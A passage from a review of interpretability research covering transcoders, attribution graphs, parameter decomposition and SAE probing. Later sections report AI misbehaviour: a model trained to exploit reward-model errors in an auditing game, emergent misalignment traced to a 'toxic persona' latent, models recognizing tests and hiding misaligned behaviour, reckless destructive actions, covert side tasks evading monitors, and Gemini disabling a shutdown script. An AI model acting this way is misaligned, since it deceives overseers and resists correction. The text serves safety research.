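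When the group replaced every MLP in the research model with this imitation, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions. Small errors accumulate in this test because each layer receives inputs that the earlier replacements altered.

### Attribution graphs

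To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues corrected the imitation so that its output matched the model's exactly. They added error nodes to supply the part of each MLP's output that the imitation missed, and froze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the model's original run. These corrections force the outputs to match, so the match is not evidence that the imitation works like the model.

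The remaining computation is simple enough to draw as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. Each edge equals the source node's value times a weight, as in the transcoder formula, except that the weight includes paths through the frozen attention heads. A latent's incoming edges add up to its input before its threshold is applied. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behavior.

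The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Suppose 80% of the direct influence on the output comes from a latent and the rest from an error node, and 75% of the direct influence on that latent comes from a token. The token then accounts for 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of the output. Completeness is a more lenient measure that gives credit for each step whose inputs are mostly latents or tokens.

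| Tool, with 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for one representative prompt, but cross-layer transcoders also did better on average, probably mainly because they give shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones. If errors supply a fifth of the influence at each step, about 60% of the influence remains after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7. This roughly matches the pattern in the table.

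### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues' graph of how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" has two main routes. One works out the last digit, using latents for numbers ending in 6, numbers ending in 9, and the two together. The other estimates the sum, using latents for numbers near 30 and 59 and then for sums near 92. Both routes feed into latents for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

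The model needs the combination latents as an intermediate step that recognizes particular combinations of digits, because no single latent can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold is applied, a latent's input is one amount set by the first number plus another set by the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6 instead of 5.

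To test the graph, the researchers changed groups of latents in the real model to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, with the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the size latents disrupted the size estimate but spared the last-digit route. These results are good evidence for two separate routes, but not for every detail of how they combine. When the researchers suppressed the latents for numbers ending in 9, the model answered 91, though by the same logic it should have answered 92.

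The group also had a rare chance to check its labels for addition, because it could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They found they had misread some latents when they relied on ordinary text. One latent they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" responded to the combination of a 6 and a 9. A concept such as refusal has no comparable list of cases, so similar mistakes would be harder to catch.

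According to Knowledge Atlas, a collection of notes on AI research, Anthropic succeeded on about 25% of the prompts it tried in its work on Haiku. The published case studies therefore show what the method can find when it works.

Other groups can now try the method on open models with software released in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* is one replication, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs, lists others by EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. By 2026, Anthropic's software also supported TopK transcoders trained at Meta.

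### Why did the model look there?

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt", but the graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, another graph traces the answer "B" to a latent on the correct option but omits how the model recognized 1945 as correct. The interventions also kept attention frozen, so they don't test this part of the computation.

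Extending the graphs to attention is possible in principle. A head compares a query from one token with a key from another. If latents *i* and *j* are active at those two tokens, their joint contribution to the attention score is

*fᵢ* × *fⱼ* × (*dᵢ*ᵀ*W_Q W_K*ᵀ*dⱼ*)

where *W_Q* and *W_K* are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. The last factor is again fixed, apart from normalization. The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 100 latents active at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, and several heads may share the work. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already included some of these links in circuits of SAE latents. Liu and Deng measure how each latent changes the queries and keys in the next layer, and find that latents take part in attention most in the middle layers.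 This helps identify latents that direct attention, but it doesn't yet explain a whole chain of attention decisions.

### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and different latents may serve the same purpose on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No latent was active on all twelve, and larger dictionaries had more specialized latents. The researchers grouped related latents by hand, which takes a lot of work and relies partly on judgment. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups latents by how they respond to a set of related prompts. Its graphs for two questions about capital cities had an average replacement score of about 0.53, but the groups had not yet been tested with interventions.

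The fixed weights between latents could in principle describe the model on every prompt at once, but most are hard to interpret because they also link many latents that never activate together. Restricting the weights to latents active on addition problems removed many of these links, and the two routes for 36 + 59 appeared as part of a more general pattern. Such a restriction is harder to choose in advance for open-ended text.

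Latents that stay inactive can matter too. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that other latents suppress when it recognizes a name. To explain why Haiku invents facts about someone, we need to know why these latents were inactive, but the standard graph includes only active ones. The group found the "can't answer" latents by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, so it had to know what to look for.

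### Is it the model's own mechanism?

A transcoder could copy an MLP's output on ordinary text and still compute it differently. Reconstruction errors can also hide the mechanism altogether. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model refused.

A broader test of the mechanism compared the effects of making the same change in the model and in its corrected imitation. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, the graph's ranking of how strongly latents influence each other correlated at 0.72 with the ranking from experiments on the model. The graphs are therefore a useful guide to which experiments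 to run, but they don't reliably predict how large the effects will be. The case studies were less demanding tests, because they usually changed whole groups of latents, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the layers where the effect was largest.

Making a graph easier to read can make it less accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path with seven steps, all of them Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to first-layer latents that write to all later layers. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark latents also strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the model works this way, the shorter graph leaves out part of its mechanism.

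## Would decomposing the weights work better?

A transcoder only imitates an MLP block, so its latents may not match the model's own mechanisms. Those mechanisms lie in the weights, the fixed numbers that the model applies to every text, and some researchers therefore want to split the weights into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give two practical reasons in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A transcoder's latents do not correspond to particular weights, so it is hard to know which weights to edit to change a behavior. It is also hard to predict what the model will do on text unlike the text researchers studied.

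Superposition adds another reason, because it distorts the connections between features as well as the features themselves.

### Interference weights

As with transcoders, the fixed connection between two latents is the inner product of a decoder direction and an encoder direction. This product is nonzero whenever the directions overlap, even if the connection serves no purpose in the model. For example, a layer might only have to copy the three features that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each feature's connection to its own copy is 1, but its connection to each of the other two copies is −½. Someone reading these nine numbers would conclude that the features suppress one another, although the task doesn't require them to.

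Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained two toy networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. Removing each weight and measuring the change in the loss would work better, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, and a dictionary of 30 million latents has about 900 trillion pairs.

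Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits as a whole. Anthropic built attribution graphs for single prompts in large part to avoid them. But Olah and colleagues published their work on interference weights as an informal note, attached "low confidence" to all its claims, and asked readers to treat it like a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting.

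In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found firmer evidence in a trained language model. They rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

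Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But nearly half of the connections in a random sample helped the model on average. Counting only connections whose benefit was statistically clear would still leave tens of millions to interpret, in a model far smaller than GPT-2. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is a better set of units rather than a better way to filter connections.

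### Why computing costs more than storing

The number of sparse features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but computing new features takes more width than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for certain families of tasks, a network of width *n* can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features.

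The proof works by counting the possible tasks. Suppose a network has to rearrange a million yes-or-no features into a specified order. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, and the same architecture needs different weights for each, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million. If each weight holds 16 bits and the network is a single square matrix, its width must be at least 1,075. A width of about 26 would be enough to store the same features with at most two active at a time, according to the compressed-sensing estimate with constants omitted. Storage needs far less width because random directions suffice, and the weights don't have to encode which task to perform.

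The bound also covers tasks in which each output is the AND of two chosen inputs, meaning that it is on only if both inputs are. It depends on several conditions:

- the same architecture must be able to perform every task in the family, or almost every one, with only the weights changing;
- each task fixes the order of its outputs;
- the network has a fixed number of layers with square matrices, and each weight holds a fixed number of bits.

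The bound applies even if only two inputs are ever active, and even if the network makes some errors. The second condition may be too strict for language models, whose later layers could adapt to features in any order, and Adler and Shavit have only weaker bounds without that condition. If something like the bound holds for language models, a model computes at most roughly as many features as it has parameters. That is still a very large number, but it is far smaller than the storage limit would allow.

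*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute more features than it has neurons. Its main task is to find the AND of every pair of inputs. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). The paper's design instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, again with a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 2, one averages all the neurons connected to both. If both inputs are on, each of these neurons has a value of at least 1. Otherwise, a few may still respond to other inputs, but their subsets differ, so the average stays close to zero.

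Small errors would accumulate over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that reduce them. A network of width *n* can then imitate logical circuits of width about *n*^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, whose depth can be any polynomial in their width. The results assume very wide networks and yes-or-no features, few of which are active at once.

They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights contains readable ANDs. A probe might therefore detect "A and B" in a model that never uses the combination, and an SAE latent might likewise represent something the model never uses.

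### Do trained networks compute this way?

The first trained example was misleading. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The network did better than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that the computations were sharing neurons. But Braun and colleagues already suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

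In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to the network's residual connection, which in effect mixed a little of the other inputs into each target. The network did well by fitting this mixture. Its advantage grew with the amount of mixing, up to a point, and disappeared when there was none. When the researchers took a network trained with the mixing and continued training it without, it lost its advantage immediately.

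In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. The fourth power favors handling every input moderately well over handling only some of them perfectly. For example, a network with no error on half its inputs and an error of 1 on the others has an average loss of 0.5 with either power. A network with an error of 0.75 on every input has an average loss of 0.56 with squares but only 0.32 with fourth powers.

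When the loss used squared errors, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. When it used the fourth power of the errors, the network learned all 100 about equally well, and ignoring half would have given about 28 times the loss. Each input activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's neuron values onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the one for the second input every time. The combinations resemble those that Hänni's group had designed by hand.

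Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so they are closer to a series of corrections than a dispute between rival groups. Together, they show that ordinary training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a network with one hidden layer and a suitable loss. Language models are trained with a different loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their computation works this way.

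### Three ways to split the weights

If several mechanisms share the same neurons, neither a neuron nor a single weight is a natural unit. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of components, each of which can involve many neurons. Ideally, the model needs only a few components for any one input, and each component is as simple as possible.

Braun's group introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component is a full set of weights for the model, and the method uses gradients to estimate how much each one contributes to the output. Storing the components takes a lot of memory. For a model with 67 million parameters, 10,000 components would contain 670 billion numbers.

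The second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix *W* into much smaller pieces called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

A subcomponent measures how far the activation points along *v* and outputs *u* scaled by that amount. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the method to Jenga, where players look for blocks they can remove without toppling the tower.

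A small extra network assigns each subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1 on each token. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's output. The lower *g* is, the more the subcomponent may shrink, and at *g* = 0 it may disappear. Another penalty keeps the importances low.

The random multipliers catch errors that would be missed by a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together. Suppose one subcomponent raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the score by 5, which shows that both matter. The multipliers also discourage splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies. If only one copy were marked as important on each token, the multipliers would leave the other copies partly switched on, and the output would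 be too large.

Random multipliers seldom find the most damaging combination, however. In the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues search for it by adjusting the multipliers step by step to do as much harm as possible. They also penalize subcomponents that are important on many tokens, because one subcomponent can otherwise combine unrelated mechanisms. The full loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

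- the change in output under the worst multipliers found;
- the change in output under random multipliers;
- the total importance of the subcomponents;
- how often each subcomponent is important;
- the size of whatever part of the weights the subcomponents leave out.

### The result on a small language model

Bushnaq's group applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings, which contain more than half of the parameters, and split the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 205 of these were important on an average token.

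They then repeated the decomposition, allowing between half and four times as many subcomponents. The number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, while the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that the method avoids the kind of splitting that affects SAEs. It does not establish how many mechanisms the model has, because the count depends on the threshold. Counting every subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million gives 9,972 in the main decomposition.

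The method also covers attention, which the attribution graphs had held fixed. Several heads in the model's second layer attend to recent tokens. The group traced this to one subcomponent in the matrix that produces queries and one in the matrix that produces keys, both spread over several heads. Removing the interaction between the two eliminated this attention in every head where it had been substantial. Another pair of subcomponents links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", sometimes even when the verb and the "it" are unrelated.

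With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. The SAE with 16 million latents scored 10% on a similar measure when it replaced one layer of GPT-4, but the two models are too different for a close comparison. On the small model, the subcomponents preserved predictions better than standard transcoders with similar numbers of active units, but they no longer had a clear lead when the training objectives were matched.

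The decomposition also fails under a strong enough attack. The table shows how much the model's predictions changed when the group searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original predictions (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the predictions are much worse than uniform guessing. The ideal for Bushnaq's group is that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination. The decomposition is well short of this, though the group say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

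The weights also may not be a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah's group imagine a layer that has to double two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, while two separate components of 2 would add up to 4. The shared weight could count as one component, but features that overlap only partly would share only part of their weights, leaving no such unit. Bushnaq's group saw signs of the simpler case in some subcomponents, which seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation pointed along *v* or against it.

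Splitting the weights doesn't get rid of interference either. To find how one subcomponent affects another in a later layer, researchers again have to multiply the direction the first writes to the residual stream by the direction the second reads from it. Turner and colleagues expect these products to contain the same kinds of spurious connections.

SAEs have been trained at a much larger scale. Goodfire trained them on DeepSeek R1, which has 10,000 times as many parameters as this model, and the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has nearly 900 times as many latents as the decomposition has subcomponents. That dictionary covers only one layer, though, while the subcomponents cover every attention and MLP matrix in their model. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The steady count of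 live subcomponents is encouraging, but it comes from small models, and a model with billions of parameters may have many more rare mechanisms.

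## Does it make models more transparent?

A tool makes a model more transparent if people can use it to learn things about the model that they could not easily learn otherwise. Sometimes they know what they want to detect, such as a user's intention to cause harm. They can then usually collect labeled examples and train a classifier, and SAEs have mostly performed worse than such classifiers. At other times they hope to discover something nobody thought to look for, and an unsupervised method should have the advantage there. SAEs have contributed to several discoveries of this kind, although simpler methods could have led to some of them too.

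### Detecting a named concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, ranging from whether a headline ran on the front page to whether one sentence implies another. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, took the layer 20 activation at the last token, and computed its latents with Gemma Scope. They then kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The five competing methods used the raw activation: an ordinary linear probe (also a logistic regression), a regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbor classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

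With so many comparisons, some SAE probes will win by luck. To account for this, the group imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on the test data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve this person's results. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would have fallen slightly.

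SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any setting the group tried with scarce, imbalanced or unreliable labels. The group tested scarce and unreliable labels because SAEs seemed more likely to help there, since a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise in the training data. The tests cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes also did worse on average than the linear probe when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

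A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score dropped to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase. A reader could not have predicted this from the description.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and SAE probes did outperform the baseline more often. But the advantage shrank when the baseline could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

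| SAE probe uses | Baseline uses | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever validates better | Last token or learned attention, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern, with promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappearing when the group looked hard for a strong baseline. Probing scores rose slightly with release date across eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to the Matryoshka SAE, but the trend was not statistically significant.

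### Harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test in March 2025 on a concept that matters more for safety. Their probes had to detect when a user of Gemma 2 9B was asking for something harmful, even if a jailbreak (wording designed to get around the model's refusals) disguised the request. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

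A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit it and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The original SAEs' training data did not include the model's side of conversations, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

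They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations. This suggests that the reconstructions lost some of the information about harmful intent. This loss does not explain why the latents did poorly with the information that remained. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the linear probe blends many features together, or it may have one that the SAE missed.

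Sam Marks, who led the feature circuits work, thinks the test is weaker evidence about SAEs than it seems. In an exchange with the DeepMind researchers, he argued that even a perfect decomposition might not yield sparse probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would not have been troubled if the SAE probes had done slightly worse, but that such a large gap implies the SAE did not find the right concepts.

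Another reader pointed out that the model's concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A latent might track the model's own version of harmful intent, which agrees with the human labels on most prompts. A probe trained on those labels would then score higher on the benchmark, even though the latent describes the model more accurately. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as refusals. That would be a better test of transparency, but the loss of information in the reconstructions would still count against the SAE.

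For practical monitoring, a linear probe is the better starting point when good labels are available, since it takes little compute and needs no dictionary. Marks sees more promise for SAEs where people know which concept they care about but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For instance, it may be hard to find data that separates a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. The classifiers trained on biased biographies were a simple case, since the researchers removed the classifiers' reliance on gender without any data in which gender and profession varied independently. Others doubt that such cases will be common, because people could put a lot of effort into collecting better data instead.

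### Were the labels wrong?

A latent may also fail because its description is wrong. In the probing study, one latent detected Italian subjects with a score of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced automatic descriptions with labels from human data. They say in their subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", in reply to AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done badly at both steering and detection. But they tested only steering, so their findings don't change the probing results.

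The researchers used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They discarded tags with too few posts and latents with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. To test a match, they held the latent at a high value while Gemma 2 9B answered unrelated instructions. A judge model rated how fluent each answer was, how well it followed the instruction, and whether the labeled concept appeared.

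Steering with randomly chosen latents and their published descriptions introduced the named concept much less successfully than asking for it in the prompt. The new matches closed most of that gap. On several forums, the overall score was about as high as AxBench's result for LoRA, a common method of light fine-tuning, but still below prompting. Dropping the requirement that a latent affect the output made only a modest difference, so for these latents, a label based on when the latent is active usually also predicted what it does.

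This is good evidence that some latents are more meaningful than their published descriptions suggest. But the selected latents steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions, so part of the improvement came from choosing better latents. The researchers also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. The 50 best matches from a dictionary of 131,000 latents are weak evidence about the rest. The method can also label only concepts that someone has already tagged, which loses part of what made SAEs attractive.

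### Finding what nobody was looking for

Without labels, an SAE can show which latents are active on a set of texts, and an unexpected one may point to a problem in the dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard test of grammaticality. When they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of its sentences, the majority judgment differed from the label for a quarter of them. In another dataset, the latent that best separated human from AI-written text responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a period and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could separate them without learning anything about style.

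Smith's group found a similar flaw in their own data, where harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting details such as closing brackets. But in both of Kantamneni's cases, a linear probe could have revealed the problem. The researchers ran the probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most to punctuation. An SAE still has some advantages, since it separates several patterns where a probe gives only one, and the descriptions already exist for popular open models.

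A harder test is to find a goal that has been deliberately hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and others trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models (the models that score answers during training) would rate highly, including exploiting their known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the objective using SAEs, attacks on the model's behavior and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

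The result shows that SAEs can help expose a hidden goal, but not that they were necessary. Marks later noted that semantic search, which looks for training documents by meaning rather than exact words, was a good baseline. The training data included documents describing the errors the model was meant to exploit, so anyone who found them had a strong clue. If a goal arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find. A version of the game in which the auditors had the weights but not the data would be a better test of what SAEs add.

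### Comparing a model before and after training

Investigators can narrow the search by looking only at what training changed. OpenAI did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025) used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such fine-tuning. Several of the latents that became more active seemed to represent misaligned characters, and a "toxic persona" latent had the strongest effect.

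Steering the original model toward this latent produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it made such answers less frequent. Its activity also helped predict which fine-tuned models would misbehave. This is among the best examples of discovery with an SAE, because the researchers did not need to guess that a persona was involved, and they confirmed the finding by intervening. The finding also makes it plausible that narrow training generalizes so widely because it strengthens a character the model had already learned to represent. But it does not explain how fine-tuning strengthened the latent, or how the latent produces any particular answer.

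Using one fixed dictionary for both models makes the comparison simple, but the dictionary may lack latents for anything new. It can also exaggerate small changes that push latents across their thresholds. In Chopra's fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma model, activations were nearly unchanged but latent values were very different. Descriptions of the changed latents suggested that safety training affected early layers more than the other three tasks did, and that every task disturbed latents with no obvious connection to it.

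Crosscoders avoid the fixed dictionary by giving each latent a separate direction in each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and others, showed in 2025 that many latents whose directions have almost zero length in the base model were artifacts of the L1 penalty. A near-zero length is therefore not enough to conclude that fine-tuning introduced the concept.

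A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and a crosscoder rebuilds these as *c* and *b*. The penalty depends on the latent's value times the length of each direction, so the loss is

(1 − *c*)² + (0.4 − *b*)² + λ(*c* + *b*)

With λ = 1, the loss is smallest at *c* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, since any positive *b* would add more to the penalty than it would reduce the error. The feature then appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has it at 40% of the strength. The same shrinkage affects ordinary SAEs, but here it changes the conclusion about which models have the feature, as well as the feature's estimated strength.

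A shared feature can also split into two latents, one for each model. The penalty on the pair is λ(*c* + *b*), the same as for one shared latent, so training doesn't favor the shared latent. Limiting the number of active latents does favor it, because the feature then uses one active latent instead of two. When Minder's group switched to a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, both problems became much less common, and more of the latents that seemed specific to the chat model really were.

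### Use before release

Laboratories face the discovery problem whenever they assess a new model. The clearest published examples are in Anthropic's system cards, which suggest that SAEs have become one tool among several. In the best-known case, another tool worked better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an alignment assessment that included unusual and extreme scenarios. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become good at recognizing tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This made the model more transparent, because the behavioral tests alone had been misleading. The best direction came from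 a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE latents did no better. It is hard to be sure, with such edits, that the new behavior comes from reduced awareness of the test and not from a side effect of disturbing the model.

Besides SAE latents, Anthropic tried attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, *White-Box Interpretability* also lists latents labeled "security bypass", "rootkit/backdoor" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such labels can help readers find a suspicious moment in a long transcript. They are weaker evidence about the model's motives, because a latent for guilt might be active simply because the text concerns wrongdoing.

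The same caution applies to a finding about Claude Mythos 5 from June 2026. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, the actions can't be explained by the model failing to recognize what it was doing, which would be hard to rule out from behavior alone. But a model could represent an action as forbidden without choosing it for that reason.

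Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 devotes about four of its 210 pages to analyses of the model's internals. They appear in a section on how far to trust the alignment assessment. The executive summary relies on behavioral tests and monitoring and mentions no finding from those analyses. It does report that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Evidence from activations becomes more valuable if models are learning to control what their overseers read.

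Anthropic has also been developing methods whose output is easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught researchers a great deal, but that "they don't speak for themselves". The new method turns an activation directly into a written description, from which a second network has to rebuild the activation. Like an SAE, it is unsupervised, but it describes the activation in sentences instead of a list of latents. Anthropic used it alongside the older tools to assess Opus 4.6. A readable description may still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful explanations. Researchers therefore check its claims with other methods.

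### What should count as progress?

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to basic research on SAEs because of their probing results and similar failures elsewhere. They suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but kept them as a tool for exploration. That December, the team extended the argument to the whole project of reverse-engineering models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presented the change as a move toward work that researchers can test on today's models.

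The team's main complaint about its own SAE research is that it measured the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for SAEs to be useful. It now wants each project to have a proxy task, meaning a measurable problem on current models whose solution would be a step toward a larger safety goal. Finding a model's hidden objective is one example. The team also wants researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and to use complicated ones only if those fail.

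The team illustrates this with a case where Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They explained the behavior without looking inside the model. However, this depended on the written reasoning being informative, and the behavior of a model that can control its reasoning would be harder to explain this way.

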